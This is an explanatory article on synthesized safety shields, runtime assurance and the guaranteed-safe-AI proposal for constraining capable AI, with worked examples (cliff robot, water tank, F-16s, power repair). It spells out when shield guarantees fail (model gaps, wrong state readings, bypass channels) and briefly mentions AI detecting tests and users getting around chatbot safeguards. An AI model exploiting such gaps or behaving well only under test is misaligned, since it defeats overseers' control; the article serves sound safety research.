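# Correct-by-construction controllers as a safety layer for capable AI: prospects and limits

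## What a synthesized safety controller is

A correct-by-construction controller is one that a computer program derives from a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, and a formal statement of what must never happen. The derivation also proves that the controller meets this requirement in every situation the description allows. Control engineers have studied such controllers since the 1980s, initially for factories and communication networks. More recently, researchers have used them as filters around machine-learning systems, letting safe actions through and blocking or replacing the others. Whether such a filter could also constrain much more capable AI systems is disputed, largely because of what its guarantee assumes.

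### Testing, verification and synthesis

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs to look for failures, so it can't rule out faults on inputs nobody tried. Verification checks whether a finished system meets its specification, a formal statement of what must or must never happen, in every case. According to Könighofer (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, the result is either a proof that it does or a counterexample. In synthesis, the engineer supplies only the specification and an environment model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions. An algorithm constructs a system that meets the specification or reports that none exists.

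Specifications need a precise language, and the usual one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, according to the timeline that Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, gives. LTL adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Two formulas from Könighofer's lecture, in these symbols, give the flavour:

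$G\,\neg(\mathit{grant}_1 \wedge \mathit{grant}_2)$

$G\,(\mathit{request} \rightarrow X\,\mathit{grant})$

In words, the first is "always, not both grant 1 and grant 2", and the second is "always, if there is a request now, there is a grant at the next step". Both are safety properties, because any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "Every request eventually gets a grant" is a liveness property, because no finite record of events can refute it. Shields deal mainly with safety properties.

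The systems that most need such guarantees are often the hardest to verify. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action. The policy is commonly a neural network, and proving properties of a large one is difficult. Synthesizing the whole controller instead requires a complete specification of the desired behaviour, and writing one can be as hard as building the system.

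Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed a way around both obstacles, at first for hardware. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The real controller may take in car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and even the weather, which can put it beyond the reach of verification. Yet only a handful of properties are critical:

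- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without an interval of red for both.

An automaton with three ordinary states and one error state captures all of these rules. Synthesis turns this automaton into a small component, the shield, which watches the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of the rules. The shield doesn't need a model of how the controller works inside. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to learned policies, which a shield can treat as black boxes that may propose any action.

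### The safety game

To build a shield, an algorithm has to determine which states are safe, and that depends on what the environment might do next. Some early synthesis methods looked for a system under which the specification could come true, so they produced systems that were correct for only some behaviours of the environment. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, recount how several researchers, Pnueli among them, argued in 1989 for treating synthesis as a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks responses. In a safety game, the controller wins if the play never enters an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the controller correct in the worst case, and doesn't assume that the wind or the traffic has intentions.

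The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid every unsafe state for ever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm finds it by working backward from disaster. It starts with the set $F$ of all states that are not themselves unsafe, and then strikes out the states from which the controller cannot be sure of remaining in the set:

$W_0 = F$

$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in F : \text{for some action, every environment response leads from } s \text{ into } W_i \,\}$

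A state kept in one pass may have to be removed in the next, because it depended on a state that was just removed. The sets only shrink and the number of states is finite, so eventually a pass removes nothing, and the remaining states are the winning region.

A small example shows the whole procedure. A robot stands between 1 and 4 steps from the edge of a cliff, and position 0 is a fall. Each turn it moves one step toward the edge, stays where it is, or moves one step away, though never beyond position 4. Then the wind pushes it 0 or 1 step toward the edge. The specification is "always, the position is at least 1". With $s$ for the position, $m$ for the robot's move ($-1$, $0$ or $+1$) and $w$ for the wind ($0$ or $1$), the next position is

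$s' = \min(s + m,\ 4) - w$

and anything at or below 0 counts as a fall. The possible results of each move are these:

| Position | Toward the edge | Stay | Away | The shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fall | fall or 1 | 1 or 2 | away |
| 2 | fall or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | stay, away |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | everything |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | everything |

The computation begins with $W_0 = \{1, 2, 3, 4\}$. From position 1, the robot falls if it steps toward the edge, and it falls if it stays and the wind blows. But a step away leads to 1 or 2, which are both in the set, so position 1 stays in the set. From positions 2, 3 and 4, a step away also keeps the robot in the set. The first pass therefore removes nothing, so $W_1 = W_0$ and the algorithm stops. The winning region is $\{1, 2, 3, 4\}$.

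The winning region determines the last column of the table. In each position, the shield permits exactly those moves whose outcomes all lie in that region. Because the wind pushes the robot at most one step, the shield permits a move if it leaves the robot at 2 or more before the wind acts. The robot starts in the winning region, and every permitted move keeps it there, whatever the wind does. Since position 0 is outside the region, a robot under this shield never falls.

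That argument holds however the robot chooses among the permitted moves. Suppose its policy always proposes "toward the edge", and the wind blows every turn. From 4 the robot steps to 3, and the wind takes it to 2. There the shield blocks the next step forward and substitutes, say, "stay", and the wind takes the robot to 1. From then on the shield substitutes "away" every turn, so the robot steps to 2 and drifts back to 1 for as long as the wind lasts. It does nothing useful, but it does not fall. A cruder filter that checked only whether the move itself goes over the edge would have let the robot stay at 1, where the next gust would have pushed it over.

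One pass is enough for this cliff, but usually states further from the danger are unsafe too, and finding them takes more passes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid with buildings in some cells and a wind from the southwest. The first pass removes one cell next to the buildings, because whether the drone flies north or east from there, the wind can carry it into a wall. The second and third passes remove other cells, from which the wind can force a collision within two or three moves. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before any sensor could register that something is wrong.

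Their worked case, a hot-water tank, also shows what happens when the specification involves time. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. What is safe therefore depends on both the water level and how long ago the valve moved. The algorithm combines an automaton that tracks the specification, including the valve's timer, with one that describes the water, and solves the game on their 602 combined states. The resulting shield refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the specification, though it isn't stated there, because opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, possibly with no outflow, and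 from 94 litres that could bring the level to 100. Similarly, closing the valve commits the tank to losing up to 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

Authors differ on whether the controller or the environment moves first. In the cliff and drone examples, the controller acts and the environment responds. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the environment starts each round with an observation and the controller responds. The backward computation works the same way in both versions, except for the order in which it considers actions and responses. Its running time is proportional to the size of the game graph, so it is fast for a cliff with four positions but can be impractically slow for a realistic environment, whose graph may be astronomically large.

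### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In the first case, it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, which at position 2 is "stay, away". In the second, it checks the action the policy proposes, passes it through unchanged if it is safe, and replaces it with a safe one if it is not. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding; later papers mostly use pre-shielding and post-shielding.

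As far as safety goes, the two are interchangeable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn either into the other. The choices that a correcting shield would leave alone form a list, and replacing any choice that is not on a list with a safe one gives a correcting shield.

A list of safe actions is only useful to a policy that can take one as input. Several standard learning algorithms have versions that can, and with those the learner still makes the final decision. A correcting shield works with any policy, including one that has already finished training, and the policy needs no mechanism for detecting the shield. But the shield must choose which safe action to substitute. At position 2, both "stay" and "away" are safe, and the cliff specification gives no reason to prefer one. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy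 submit a ranking of actions instead of a single action, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one and override the ranking only if every entry is unsafe.

### Supervisory control

Control engineers had arrived at much the same construction in a different way. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* set out a theory for systems that change by discrete events, such as a machine starting a job or breaking down. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divides events into controllable ones, which a controller can disable (prevent from occurring), and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot, such as machine breakdowns and lost packets in a communication channel. A supervisor is a rule that determines, from the sequence of events so far, which controllable events to disable next. In the cliff example, the robot's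 moves are controllable and the push of the wind is not.

The division limits what a designer can ask for. Let $L$ be the set of event sequences that the uncontrolled system can produce, $K$ the set that the designer would like to allow, $\overline{K}$ the same set with all beginnings of its sequences included, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. Ramadge and Wonham call $K$ controllable if

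$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$

A rule is controllable if every allowed sequence remains allowed after any uncontrollable event that could come next. A rule that lets the robot stay at position 1 but forbids the fall is not controllable, because a push of the wind can turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. The supervisor has to step in earlier, while there is still an event it can disable. Striking out states in the safety game is the same kind of looking ahead.

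When the desired behaviour $K$ is not controllable, the best substitute is its largest controllable subset. Ramadge and Wonham proved that the union of controllable subsets of $K$ is also controllable, so there is a single largest one, which they describe as "minimally restrictive", although it may be empty. The supervisor that enforces it disables an event only where it must. The permitted moves in the cliff table are the least restrictive solution in this sense, because adding "stay" at position 1 or "toward the edge" at position 2 would allow a single gust to cause a fall.

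A supervisor that disables everything it can is as safe as a supervisor can be, but, as Ehlers and colleagues remark, it is hardly ever what anyone wants. The theory therefore usually also requires that the system can always still finish its task. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate safety and this requirement with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each one-way door admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, and it must always remain possible for both to get back to the rooms they started in. The least restrictive solution is a supervisor with only two states. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat move freely through the other rooms. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in and lets the mouse visit only the rooms from which it can return.

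A supervisor can disable actions but cannot force them. Ehlers and colleagues compare it to a parent, who can take options away but cannot "make things happen". In their example of a coffee machine, the supervisor can delay brewing until the machine has ground some beans, but it cannot make the machine grind them or stop a customer from pressing the button. A shield that offers a list of allowed actions is close to a supervisor, while a shield that corrects actions has more power because it issues its own commands. At position 1 of the cliff game, blocking the bad moves is enough only because the game assumes that the robot makes one of its moves every turn. Without that assumption, the robot might not move at all, and the controller would have to make it step away before the wind acts. Golaszewski and Ramadge, in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events*, later extended the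 1987 theory to controllers that can force events as well as disable them.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Within the model, the guarantee has no exceptions. Heck and colleagues split it into two properties, safety and permissiveness. Safety means that any policy combined with the shield satisfies the specification, even if the policy is badly trained or actively trying to reach the edge. Permissiveness means that the shield never changes what a policy does if the policy already satisfies the specification by itself. Probabilistic shields, which tolerate a small chance of violation where an absolute ban would block almost everything, cannot fully have both properties.

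Carrying the result over to a real system takes further assumptions. Given a shield that an algorithm has synthesized correctly and a system that starts inside the winning region, the exact statement is this:

*If the model covers the real environment, the shield observes the state correctly, and every action passes through the shield, then no policy can violate the specification.*

The first condition is model coverage. The model has to permit everything the real environment can do, though it may permit more, in which case it is a sound over-approximation. The tank model, for example, gives only a range for the inflow, which is enough if the true inflow stays within it. A looser model leaves less freedom to act, since the shield must also guard against things that never happen. Leaving out something the environment can do makes the shield less safe. If the wind on the cliff can sometimes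 push two steps and the model omits this, a robot at position 1 can obey the shield, step away to 2, and still go over. Alshiekh and colleagues write this limit into the game itself, which counts as won for the controller once the environment does something the model rules out, so the safety guarantee no longer applies after that point.

The second condition is that the shield observes the state correctly. A shield looks up which actions to permit in the current state, so a wrong reading makes it apply the permissions for a different state. If the sensor reports position 2 when the robot is at 1, the shield will permit "stay", and the wind can then push the robot into an unsafe position. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

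The third condition, complete mediation, requires that the policy act on the world only through the shield. A second channel to the robot's motors would void the proof, however good the model and the sensors, and so would switching the shield off after training. Alshiekh and colleagues state that a correcting shield has to remain in place after the learning phase. A policy trained behind one may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield always corrected them and the policy never had to learn to avoid them.

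## The case for shields: a bound that holds for any policy

Researchers who build shields don't need a policy to stop proposing unsafe actions after training, because their safety proof doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu came to this position from reactive synthesis and model checking, and André Platzer reached a similar one from theorem proving. Their central argument is that proofs about a neural network get harder as the network grows, but the statement "for every policy, the shielded system is safe" doesn't refer to any particular network, so a bigger or stranger network doesn't make it harder to prove.

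### Why the policy drops out of the proof

Aerospace engineers call the same arrangement run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the effort of verifying the safety mechanism doesn't grow with the complexity of the controller it guards, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. This matters most where the standard of proof is high, as in commercial aviation, which counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

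Nor does anyone need access to the network. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, note that a shield may be the only option when a policy comes from an outside vendor who keeps its parameters secret. One of their shields guards a neural policy that steers a quadcopter. With $\eta$ for the craft's attitude angle, $\omega$ for its angular velocity and $c$ for the command the network proposes, the whole shield is

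$\kappa = -0.48\,\eta - 1.29\,\omega$

$\text{output} = c \ \text{ if } |c - \kappa| \le 0.59, \quad \text{otherwise } \kappa$

Here $\kappa$ is the command from a simple, separately verified linear controller. Regardless of how the network works, the command that reaches the motors stays within 0.59 of $\kappa$. Across eight simulated control systems, shields of this kind corrected every unsafe command and intervened on average 1.5 times less often than those of the best earlier method.

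The second argument for shields is that they separate safety from performance. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the specification covers lanes, red lights and speed limits, while the learner learns to arrive quickly and drive smoothly. This separation also makes the shield easier to compute. A model used only to keep a drone from crashing can leave out the temperature and the delivery address, so it may be tractable even when a model of the full task is not.

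Platzer's group applies the idea to continuous motion. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead at distance $D$. The car has speed $v$, can accelerate at $A$ or brake at $B$, and reconsiders at least every $T$ seconds. A disturbance of up to $d$, such as a slope, may add to its acceleration at any time. The car can still stop if

$D > \dfrac{v^2}{2(B - d)}$

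and it may accelerate only if it would still be able to stop after a full interval of the worst case:

$D > vT + \dfrac{(A+d)T^2}{2} + \dfrac{(v + (A+d)T)^2}{2(B-d)}$

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the interval is one second, and $A$, $B$ and $d$ are 2, 6 and 1 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop, and it may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 74.4 metres away. At 70 metres it can still stop in time, but a second of acceleration could leave it 48.5 metres from the obstacle at a speed that needs 52.9 metres to stop.

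Fulton and Platzer use a theorem prover to prove that a car obeying these rules never hits the obstacle. They then derive a monitor from the proof, which checks each proposed action as the car drives. Their method, justified speculative control, lets a reinforcement learner choose freely among the actions that pass. The theorem holds for any policy the learner arrives at, provided the differential equations describe the car accurately.

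### Probabilistic shields

Fulton and Platzer count every disturbance that the model allows, however unlikely. They argue that even a disturbance with a probability of 5% can't safely be ignored, because it may well happen on a long enough drive. For some systems, though, no action meets that standard. If a drone shares the sky with erratic aircraft, a collision is possible wherever it flies, so its winning region may be empty. Probabilistic shields instead limit the chance of an accident.

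They rely on a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Let $r_h(s)$ be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For other states, $r_0(s) = 0$ and

$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, r_{h-1}(s')$

$r_h(s) = \min_a \ \text{risk}_h(s,a)$

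The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. If no action qualifies, a fallback has to take over, such as braking, landing or choosing the least risky option. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold relative to the safest available action, so at least one action always passes. The horizon $h$ is usually finite because, given unlimited time, an accident with a small chance at every step becomes certain. Designers may set $h$ to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

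These definitions have a known flaw. They calculate an action's risk on the assumption that the policy will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but nothing forces it to. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the probability of disaster within four steps must be at most 10%. Action A is harmless, and action B carries a 10% risk each time. The shield permits B at the first step because following it with A three times stays within the limit. It permits B again at each later step because it doesn't count the risk already taken. A policy that always chooses B therefore has a 34% chance of disaster.

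This design was a deliberate choice. The alternative, which keeps account of past risks, is harder to compute and can penalize a policy for a risk that turned out well. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives tractability as the reason for leaving past risk out. But the flaw undermines what makes shields attractive, a bound that holds for any policy. The overall limit holds if a policy takes one risk and is careful afterwards, but not if it is reckless throughout, so relying on the limit requires some knowledge of the policy.

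Newer shields repair this by keeping a budget. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach to each state a number $q$, the probability of disaster that the policy may still incur. Every action must come with a budget $q'(s')$ for each possible next state, such that

$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q$

and no budget may be smaller than the risk that is unavoidable in that state. In the example, the policy starts with $q = 0.1$. Choosing B leads to disaster with probability 0.1, which uses up the whole sum, so the budget after surviving B is 0 and only A remains. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total probability of disaster then stays within the original limit during both training and use. The policy does lose a little of its black-box status, because it now has to decide how to divide the remaining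 risk among the possible next states.

Other versions allocate the risk differently. *RECREG* (2026) gives each time step its own allowance and can switch to a safe policy. If that policy meets the limit from the start and the allowances add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Allowances of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on would never total more than 0.1, but later steps would soon be allowed almost no risk. *ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget in settings without a known model, where its conditions hold only approximately.

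No budget can restore everything that an absolute shield offers. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example in which the probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. The system enters one of two states with equal probability, and each state has a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one state has a risk of 0.5 and meets the specification, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to end in disaster. On any one run, the shield observes only one state and cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. If it permits both fatal actions, it lets through the policy that always chooses them. If it blocks either, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

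Heck and colleagues respond with shields that take the history into account and use recorded runs to become gradually more permissive, while always keeping the overall bound. In their experiments, these shields were significantly more permissive than the other safe shields, but building them can require large collections of histories.

### Backup controllers

A shield computed in advance must specify a response for every state, while the Simplex architecture needs only a way to recover from danger. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about twenty years earlier. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A decision module switches to a simpler, verified backup controller before the system leaves the states from which the backup can still recover.

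The switch has to come early. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has broken no rule yet but can no longer stop. The hard part of classic Simplex is therefore verifying the backup controller and proving that the switch always comes in time. Engineers have a direct method for doing this in linear systems with linear limits, but not in nonlinear ones.

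Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for a verified backup controller by checking its plans as the system runs. Each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends the proposal into a full plan, which begins with that command and ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely.
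3. The decision module simulates the plan or, where disturbances are possible, computes all the states it could lead to.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and executes its first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The proof is an induction over steps. The stored plan is safe from the current state, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. Executing one command leaves the rest of the plan, which is still safe from the next state. This holds whatever either controller proposes. The parts that must be trusted are the decision module, the model and the first plan. For a group of aircraft, the first plan might be to fly in separate circles forever. For a car, a plan could end with pulling over and stopping.

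The advanced controller thus only has to issue recoverable commands, not be correct in general. A command is recoverable if the next state still has a safe plan whatever disturbance occurs. A second theorem shows that the advanced controller's commands always go through without interference if they are all recoverable and the other two components work as well as possible.

Black-box Simplex was tested in simulation on groups of F-16s. The backup controller was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system's lookup table, which originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of that system had covered encounters between two aircraft. When three F-16s flew toward the centre of a circle under the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With black-box Simplex enforcing a minimum separation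 of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, described by 240 variables, it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft formed a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a four-aircraft case that was safe under either controller, black-box Simplex let the aircraft pass at 1,600 feet, while the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart by making much larger detours.

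### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. For systems that move continuously, control engineers often prefer a filter that adjusts a command only as far as safety requires. Suppose the state $x$ changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, and let $b(x)$ be a function that is zero or positive exactly on the set of safe states. The function $b$ is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available command satisfies

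$\nabla b(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, b(x)$

for a fixed constant $\alpha > 0$. The left side is the rate at which $b$ changes. Well inside the safe set, $b$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it has to fall more slowly, and at the edge, where $b(x) = 0$, it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore never leaves the set. At each moment the filter takes the command the policy wants and executes the closest one that meets the condition. Hobbs and colleagues credit such filters with smooth and minimally invasive corrections.

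All the difficulty is in choosing $b$. For a car approaching a wall, distance alone won't work, because its rate of change is $-v$ whatever the driver does with the pedals at that instant. A better choice, if disturbances are left aside, is the distance minus the braking distance,

$b = D - \dfrac{v^2}{2B}$

At $b = 0$ the condition becomes $a \le -B$ for the acceleration $a$, so the filter requires full braking, which the car can still do. Far from the wall, the driver barely notices the filter. A suitable $b$ can be hard to find for complicated systems. Mehmood and colleagues add that the optimization inside such a filter may have no solution at some step, or the solver may perform poorly, and either can make the method unsafe. Their own architecture would still have a stored plan in those cases.

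### The experiments

The first experiments on shielded reinforcement learning were small. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells, a simulated car driving round a block, the submarine game Seaquest and a water tank. Synthesizing a shield took at most two seconds in the cases for which they report times. On the grids and in the car simulation, only unshielded learners crashed, and shielded ones tended to learn faster. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and left the score unchanged. On the larger grid, the robot found the best route only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected.

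*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports two demonstrations with a delivery drone in a grid world. In the first, a second drone shares the airspace, and the model assumes that this drone is trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded learner never crashed, and it learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner needed. The unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward, but it had to learn from crashes to avoid the moves that the shield blocks.

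In the second demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it flew around the buildings and its final reward was lower. Allowing a small risk was worthwhile here, even though the shield doesn't add up the risk it allows over time.

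Shields are nevertheless little used in mainstream reinforcement learning, partly because connecting the tools took specialist work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reduces that work to three steps in an ordinary Python script. MiniGridSafe, the paper's library of small grid environments, generates the formal model automatically. TempestPy then computes the risk of every action in every state, and a wrapper hides the unsafe actions from the learner.

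The results cover five runs of each setting. In one environment, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and slips with probability 0.1. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the other environment, an adversary hunts the agent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and persistently evaded capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary.

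In MiniGridSafe the formal model and the environment match by construction, and Alshiekh and colleagues also used exact models for their grids. These experiments are therefore good evidence about how a shield affects learning, but they can't test what happens when the formal model is wrong.

### Two cases from aviation

The best-known rescue by a system of this kind happened in May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun installing in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues present the system as run time assurance with a person as the primary controller. The system guards against one event,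 flying into the ground, and responds with one manoeuvre.

A second example is a shield, with machine-checked proofs, for a complex automatic system. ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation collision-avoidance system, advises pilots to climb or descend, relying mainly on a large table computed by optimization. Earlier analysis had found situations in which its advice could lead a pilot who followed it into a collision, even though safe advice existed. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built a safety controller with a library of seven plans, such as descending at 1,500 feet per minute and then at 2,500.

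It guarantees only that two aircraft will be at least 100 feet apart vertically when their paths cross. The proof assumes exactly two aircraft, straight and steady horizontal flight, and a pilot who follows the advice within a set delay. In simulations that met these assumptions, near mid-air collisions disappeared. Kouskoulas and colleagues then added realistic tracking noise that the model did not include. On some 12,000 encounters chosen because ACAS X handled them badly, the rate of near collisions fell from about 90% to about 45%. On 500,000 typical encounters, where dangerous situations are rare, it fell by only 3.6%, from 1.69 to 1.63 per 10,000. The safety controller also could not veto advice in these trials. It added a penalty to advice it classified as unsafe, which ACAS X weighed against its other penalties. In the difficult encounters, the safety controller did better when it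 replaced the ACAS X logic entirely.

### What the builders concede

Shields can slow learning as well as speed it up. An agent that never enters a dangerous state may understand its task less well, and a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. Könighofer and colleagues warn that the problem grows when designers use coarse over-approximations to keep the model manageable. When a shield corrects an action after the agent has chosen it, the agent may also credit the wrong action for the reward, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that was executed. Shi and colleagues found that needless interventions in a finished system can also make the controlled machine less stable.

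The larger concession is that a shield needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable. If what is safe depends on the state of the environment, then some description of the environment has to determine which actions to block. Writing that description takes expertise that most machine-learning practitioners lack, and Pranger and Könighofer automate it only for their own grid worlds. Their tool also lists every state explicitly, which confines it to small environments.

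Hobbs and colleagues emphasize that run time assurance provides a guarantee that holds for any controller, but they write that engineers should still have some confidence in the primary controller. Run time assurance, in their view, is meant to increase confidence in safety.

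## The case for guaranteed safe AI

Writing a shield's environment model and solving the safety game both get harder as the environment grows. Some AI safety researchers propose having AI systems do most of this work and a small component that people can trust check the results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. The paper, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, focuses on AI systems that may match or exceed people in general ability.

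Dalrymple and colleagues don't think tests are enough for capable AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare this to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

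### World model, specification and verifier

The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation. Three components produce the guarantee, and the paper ranks the ways of building each by how much safety they would give if they worked.

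| Component | Job | Examples from the lower levels | Examples from the higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | Describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | A trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3); models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws (4) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | Describes which effects are acceptable | Human judges' intuitions (1); natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties (6); everything people might want, in every context (7) |
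| Verifier (0–10) | Establishes whether the system meets the specification in the model | Ad hoc tests (1); automated searches for failures (4, 5) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9); a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Most existing shields already have one, but they pair it with hand-written rules for a few limited properties, which is level 3 on the specification scale. The proposal is more ambitious mainly in its specification and world model. Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller, but they probably can't for something like an economy, so language models would draft it as a set of readable programs for experts to audit.

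### From proposal to fallback

In a hypothetical use of this architecture, a storm has damaged 20 substations, and a hospital has generator fuel for 240 hours. Each hour, a repair crew can either inspect one substation, which reveals up to 10 broken switches, or repair one switch. These facts make up the world model. The specification is that the crew finishes all the work within 240 hours.

An AI proposes a program for directing the crew. The program may be thousands of lines long and may reorder the jobs every hour according to traffic and weather. With it the AI submits a certificate, which is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. Here the certificate is a single formula, in which $x$ is the number of substations the crew has yet to inspect and $y$ is the number of known broken switches:

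$V = 11x + y$

The gatekeeper, the trusted component between the AI and the world, then checks that $V$ falls at every step. An inspection lowers $11x$ by 11 and raises $y$ by at most 10, so $V$ falls by at least 1. A repair lowers $V$ by exactly 1. Since $V$ starts at 220, is always a whole number and reaches 0 only when no work is left, the crew must finish within 220 hours. The gatekeeper must also confirm that the program always orders one of these two actions while work remains, because leaving the crew idle doesn't lower $V$.

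If the program passes, the operator deploys it for a limited time, say 24 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system which hasn't passed a new check by the end of its term should shut down or move to a safe mode. A shorter term leaves less to verify and less time for errors in the model to matter. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

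$(1-\varepsilon)^n$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, that is 99% for 100 steps but only about 90% for 1,000.

During those 24 hours, a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If an inspection reveals 12 broken switches, $V$ rises by 1, which the model rules out, so the proof no longer applies. A backup controller then has to take over in time to act, perhaps by moving the hospital's patients before the fuel runs low.

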